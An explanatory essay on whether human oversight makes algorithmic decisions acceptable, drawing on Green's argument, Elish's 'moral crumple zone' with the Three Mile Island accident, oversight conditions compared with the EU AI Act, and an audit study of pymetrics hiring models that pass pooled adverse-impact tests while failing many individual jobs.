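1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if people can do the job, for example by noticing mistakes and overriding the right recommendations.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes a faulty algorithm acceptable without fixing it, and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line staff.
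5. So governments should stop treating human oversight as enough to justify using an algorithm.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because the evidence since Green wrote in 2021 is more mixed. Most judges in one city made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm, but 10% made better ones, and Allegheny's call screeners seem to have reduced a racial gap. It is too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms, but there is good evidence against assuming that they can, and the conclusion needs only this weaker claim.

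Green's remedy, institutional oversight, fits that mixed evidence because it would allow human oversight wherever an agency could show in advance that such oversight works. Green would not allow an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge.

Green would also require public approval. In Amsterdam, this might have stopped Smart Check, which the Participation Council opposed but could not block. But the model looked good in tests and failed only when the city used it on new applications. Approval should therefore expire unless the agency shows results from real use by a set date. In a public vote, a majority may also approve a system whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority.

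### The moral crumple zone

The fourth step in Green's argument resembles an idea in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who built or managed it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

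Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but they had been given the wrong information. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters, and the plant's testing procedures included shortcuts to save money. Official investigators described these wider problems but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

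A recruiter can be in a similar position. The employer chooses the software, the developer knows its error rates, and a manager sets the deadline. If the shortlist turns out to be discriminatory, all three can say the recruiter made the final decision. The comparison is imperfect because a biased shortlist, unlike the reactor accident, may never come to light. When an applicant sues for discrimination, the employer usually pays, not the recruiter. The recruiter is at greater risk of blame inside the organisation, where retraining or dismissing one person costs less than replacing the software.

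### What else a human decision is for

Defenders of human oversight can reject the second step of Green's argument, because human review may be valuable even if it doesn't make the results more accurate. Green takes several reasons for this view seriously. People tend to find algorithmic decisions less trustworthy and less fair, and being judged by an algorithm can feel dehumanising. Some philosophers also argue that justice requires somebody to consider the individual's circumstances. This reply is strongest for decisions such as sentencing, where the defendant is owed an explanation as well as a correct prediction. But a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a file does not give the person that kind of attention, so the argument supports only oversight more demanding than most organisations provide.

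Human judgement also helps with cases missing from the training data. For example, an applicant's former employer may have closed after a flood, leaving a gap in her record and nobody to give a reference. A model trained before the flood cannot have learned what the gap means, but a recruiter can understand it from one sentence in her letter. The benefit depends on someone reading the letter, and on recruiters being as generous to one group's unusual stories as to another's.

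A person who contests a decision brings new information, such as proof that a debt belonged to somebody else, and gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the result. This avoids much of the difficulty of routine review, in which reviewers look for rare mistakes in hundreds of ordinary files.

However, an appeal helps only the people who make one. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 people in each of two groups, and a perfect reviewer corrects every mistake that is appealed. If 20% of the wrongly rejected people in Group A appeal and 5% of those in Group B do, 80 mistakes remain in Group A and 95 in Group B. The appeals have created a gap between the groups, even though the reviewer treated everybody fairly. An organisation can reduce this effect by telling everyone how to appeal, in plain language, and by checking whether an error found on appeal also affected people who didn't appeal.

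### What an effective reviewer needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The reviewer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The table applies these to a recruiter and compares them with the AI Act:

| Condition | What it could mean for a recruiter | Closest duty in the AI Act |
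|---|---|---|
| Power | Can change a decision without being punished for it | Authority, and the ability to override or stop the system |
| Information | Sees the full application and knows where the model tends to fail | Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output |
| Self-control | Is alert and has time to think | Awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to find mistakes, not just clear the queue | None that is explicit |

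The Act is best at giving reviewers the power to intervene and the information they need. It does less for their self-control, because knowing about automation bias doesn't reduce fatigue. Their intentions are hard to regulate, but employers can influence them through pay and targets. For example, a recruiter who earns a bonus for speed has a reason to accept whatever the software recommends.

The conditions help explain some of the field results. Allegheny's screeners had information the algorithm lacked and could use it. Virginia's judges had plenty of power, but many had aims other than the one the tool served. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee fairness. A recruiter could be alert, powerful, well informed and sincerely trying to help the employer, and still believe that women make worse managers.

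### Audits that a biased tool can pass

An audit can find gaps between groups that individual reviewers miss, but audits deserve the same scrutiny as reviewers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

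The researchers applied the four-fifths rule that US agencies use to identify adverse impact. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the tool passes easily, as it did in earlier research by pymetrics.

When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. The failing positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

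An invented set of ten jobs, each with 100 applicants from each of two groups, shows how the average can hide this:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the jobs | 522 of 900 (58%) | 495 of 900 (55%) | 0.95 |
| The tenth job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.50 |
| All ten jobs | 582 of 1,000 (58%) | 525 of 1,000 (53%) | 0.90 |

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the result differently to Dunham, saying that a model can favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so that the two biases cancel out. That can happen, but the study's figures suggest dilution mattered more. White applicants fell below the four-fifths line in only 0.5% of positions, so few jobs had a strong bias in the other direction.

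US guidelines already tell employers to assess each job separately, but New York's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example as pooling all that data in one calculation. An employer could then publish a good result that has little to do with the job it is trying to fill.

Testing each job separately has a weakness too, because a gap must also be statistically significant. The usual test is:

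z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the two groups' selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose a model recommends 60% of one group and 45% of another, a ratio of 0.75. With 100 applicants in each group, *z* is 2.1 and the job fails the test, but with 30 in each, *z* is 1.2 and it passes. Small employers can therefore pass for lack of data. An auditor should look at each job, then combine similar jobs that use the same model to see whether small gaps consistently favor the same group.

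An auditor who tests hundreds of models will also make the opposite mistake, failing some fair ones by chance. The figures above adjust for this. Without the adjustment, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants.

A failed test doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. About 60% of applicants had not given their race. The results come from one vendor's games, which may behave differently from software that reads résumés.

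The failures among real applicants are still a warning against auditing only the developer's work. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it. In a study the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The constraints didn't prevent those failures. One possible reason is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the people in the training data, though the study doesn't test this.

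Even an audit of every job would not show how often different employers reject the same person. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions were independent, the figure would be roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. The researchers did a more careful calculation using each position's own rate and also found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. One cause is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year.

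Bommasani and colleagues think this pattern may be distinctive to centralised screening. They compared it with an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms, where repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance. But the fictional applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful, independent recruiters may all reject a weak one. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repetition comes from the shared software.

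To find out, researchers would need data on the same real applicants from several vendors, and a measure of how well those applicants could do the jobs. pymetrics shared its data voluntarily and could not veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from doing the same, and recommend that legislators consider making such access compulsory, as the EU has done for very large online platforms.
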